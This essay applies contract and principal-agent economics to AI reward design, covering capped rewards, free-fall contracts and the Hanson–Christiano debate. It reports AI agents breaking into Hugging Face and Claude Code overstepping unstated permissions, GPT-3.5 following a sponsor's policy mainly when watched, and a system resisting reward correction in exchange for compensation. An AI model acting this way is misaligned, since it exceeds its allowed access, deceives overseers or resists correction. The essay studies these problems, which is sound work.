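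Economists call an agreement a complete contingent contract if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts specify far less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting is expensive, or because a court couldn't verify the facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards for AI systems have gaps for similar reasons, and that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

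In one example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person with the same written contract would walk around it, because human contracts also have implied terms. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she might feel guilty.

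People credit fixed wages with some of the good behavior that these implied terms produce. A mover on a fixed wage has no financial reason to rush, and she knows from social norms that she shouldn't break the vase. A fixed reward removes the robot's reason to rush, but the routes through and around the vase still earn the same. Fixed rewards are therefore a weaker safeguard for the robot unless something else gives it a reason to avoid the vase.

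A general penalty for breaking things would not be an adequate substitute, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation and count that condemnation against taking them. They think outside penalties such as fines would be hard to apply to an AI system, but that designers could build in something like guilt.

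A language model trained on human writing can usually predict that people will object if it deletes a colleague's archive, but it may not give that objection any weight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so even though they knew it was unethical and outside their task. Claude Code overstepped only when its prompt didn't state its permissions, so implied terms seem to be a poor replacement for written ones.

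Law may fill some of the gap. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on economics and the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Legal duties on developers and users don't depend on the model caring about anything, but they can only make people write better instructions and restrictions, which the model may still not follow.

Another idea from contract economics is to sell the business to the agent, so that the agent bears every consequence of its decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an AI version in which the reward for a system that tags photographs on a social network might also depend on advertising income, staff recruitment and bad publicity. This broader reward leaves out fewer consequences, but without a cap it also gives the agent a reason to improve each of those figures by any means.

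A cap could help if an advanced system resisted a correction to its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that designers plan for having to compensate such a system, as a company might pay a contractor to accept new terms. A cap would limit the compensation because an agent that can earn at most 100 points can't lose more than 100 by accepting a new reward. An agent with an unlimited reward could demand almost any amount.

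### When the pay stops

An employee who hears that wages will end tomorrow can stop work tomorrow, but an agent that learns only from past payments reacts more slowly. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) calculates how a principal could take advantage of this delay.

In their example, each success is worth 1 to the principal. Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and never succeeds. A quick job costs it 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and a thorough job costs it 1/2 and always succeeds. The principal pays the agent a share of each success. The agent prefers the quick job once its share passes 1/3, and the thorough job once it passes 2/3. At either share, the principal keeps an average of 1/3 per round, and no unchanging contract earns it more.

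The agent uses a "mean-based" learning rule. It adds up what each action would have earned in every round so far and rarely picks one whose total is clearly below the highest. Suppose there are 1,200 rounds. For the first 600, the principal pays just over 2/3 and the agent does thorough jobs. After that, the principal pays nothing. The table gives the running totals, leaving out the tiny amount above 2/3.

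| Rounds completed | Do nothing | Quick job | Thorough job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

When the pay stops, the total for the thorough job immediately falls below the total for the quick job, which stays above zero until the final round. The agent therefore keeps doing quick jobs without pay, and its own total falls to zero. The principal earns 200 in the paid half and 300 in the unpaid half, or 500 in all, compared with 400 from the best unchanging contract.

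Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that when the principal pays a share of the output, no other sequence of contracts earns the principal more from a mean-based agent. In some settings, both the principal and the agent do far better than under the best unchanging contract.

The method fails against an agent that uses a more careful rule, known as no-swap-regret learning. For each action, such an agent checks whether another action would have been better in the rounds where it chose that one. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) describes the same limit in earlier research on repeated games. The principal also loses much of the advantage if it is unsure how long the relationship will last.

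A deployed model whose weights no longer change is a more extreme case. Its training rewards have stopped, but it keeps working at the same standard because nothing updates it, so an overseer doesn't need a wage just to keep it working. Slow or absent updating also makes promises and threats less effective. A mean-based agent would respond to a new cap only after working under it for some time. The threat of losing a wage would not deter it from misconduct it had never tried, unless it had seen what happened to others who tried it.

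Language models can also read an offer and reason about it, so they may respond to promises as well as past rewards. If they do, an overseer who planned to stop the payments would damage the trust that fixed payments depend on.

### What principal-agent research shows about AI risk

The difference between employees and AI agents was also central to a dispute about whether economics gives reason to expect an AI disaster. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which people gradually lose control as AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or fewer complaints. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this scenario didn't fit the large body of research on principals and agents.

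That research studies agency rents, the extra an agent can earn because its principal can't see everything it knows and does. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in their models are typically modest. Hanson lists many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents that coordinate easily. But he says researchers have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom would be better off with more capable ones. In his view, anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different has to show why.

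Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano about this, and he said he did not expect unusually high rents. He thought people might even become richer in absolute terms, but he worried that AI systems would use their earnings to compete with people for influence, possibly by violence. Principal-agent models measure what an agent gains from the job but not how it uses those gains afterwards.

Carlier and Davidson also found only two models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, although they searched widely and consulted specialists. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it is easy to write a model without that assumption. Suppose a principal rewards an agent for lowering carbon dioxide emissions and doesn't think of a chemical reaction that would lower them but indirectly kill everyone. The reward could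 then give the agent an incentive to use that reaction. This conclusion follows so directly that economists have had little reason to study it. A commenter objected that real employers are often unaware of things too, and that economists would have built such models if the models explained much.

Carlier and Davidson seem right that modest rents in these models are weak evidence about actions the models leave out. But this problem affects fixed pay less than performance pay. An overseer who pays by the gigabyte rewards every way of freeing disk space, including those nobody has thought of, while a fixed payment rewards none of them. The weak point of a fixed payment is its misconduct clause, because an overseer can't penalise misconduct it doesn't recognise.

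The models also depend on somebody enforcing the contract. Carlier and Davidson expect this to hold while AI systems are about as intelligent as people, and think people would soon stop using systems that ignored their contracts. One reader doubted that people would stop, since they might tolerate small losses from a profitable system. Another argued that enforcement doesn't matter, because designers direct an AI system by setting its motives, and it has no reason to break a contract that consists of its own motives. But designers who could set motives that precisely would hardly need a cap or a wage.

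### Responses inherited from human text

Phelps and Ranson tested more directly how language models behave when two principals want different things. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old, to act for a customer while also representing Shell Oil, whose values the prompt described. The customer preferred an electric car, and the shop had a Tesla and a petrol Porsche. The prompt also stated who would see the model's explanation.

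GPT-3.5 chose the Porsche in 62% to 77% of trials when Shell would see the explanation, and in 0% to 9% when Shell would not. GPT-4 nearly always chose the Porsche. GPT-3.5 behaved rather like an employee who follows company policy only when the boss is watching, but it may have been playing a role, since the prompt described both the policy and the boss. The trials also offered the model no payment.

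*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) adds a cost of effort. In its game, an agent is charged for requesting information that mainly helps a teammate, and others can barely tell whether it made the request. The paper also describes research in which the agent is a company that sells text and could secretly switch to a cheaper model. The comparison with paid work holds well in that case because the company has costs, wants money and can lose customers.

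One reply to many of the objections above is that models trained on human writing may have inherited human responses to pay. Their training data includes many accounts of people who keep bargains, fear being fired or take pride in a job. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that three early chatbots showed trust and reciprocity in economic games without being told to play a character. But telling them to be selfish or unselfish changed their choices more than switching to a different model or game did. If a model's response to pay depends on the character it is playing, a change in the prompt could make it act like a selfish employee instead of a loyal one.

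A model offered money may also say it is more motivated without performing better. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that offering money to Mistral 7B, a small open model, raised its rating of its own motivation before the task from 81.0 to 85.0. Its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01, and its answers were a little shorter.

Habits learned from human text could both help and undermine fixed pay. A model that had learned to respect an employer's unwritten rules might also have learned to slow down on a flat wage, even though effort is no burden to it.

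*Artificial Effort* (2026) has a useful design for testing whether a model's response to payment is inherited from text or comes from reward. It gives a model either a standard or a human persona, and either offers it money or doesn't. If the offer changes the model's behavior only with the human persona, the response comes from the persona. Researchers could also compare versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning. A response inherited from text should already be present before this training, whereas a desire that comes from reward should grow during it, as o3's sensitivity to its grader did.

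A more demanding test would train two copies of a model on different sets of fictional documents. In one set, workers on fixed wages are proud of staying within their instructions, and in the other, they do as little as possible. Both copies would then do the same server clean-up for a fixed payment, which arrives only some of the time. If the copies behave differently, the documents affect how a model responds to pay. If neither copy changes its behaviour after repeated failures to pay, the offer is probably working as a cue and not as an incentive, in which case the overseer could get the same effect from the words alone.
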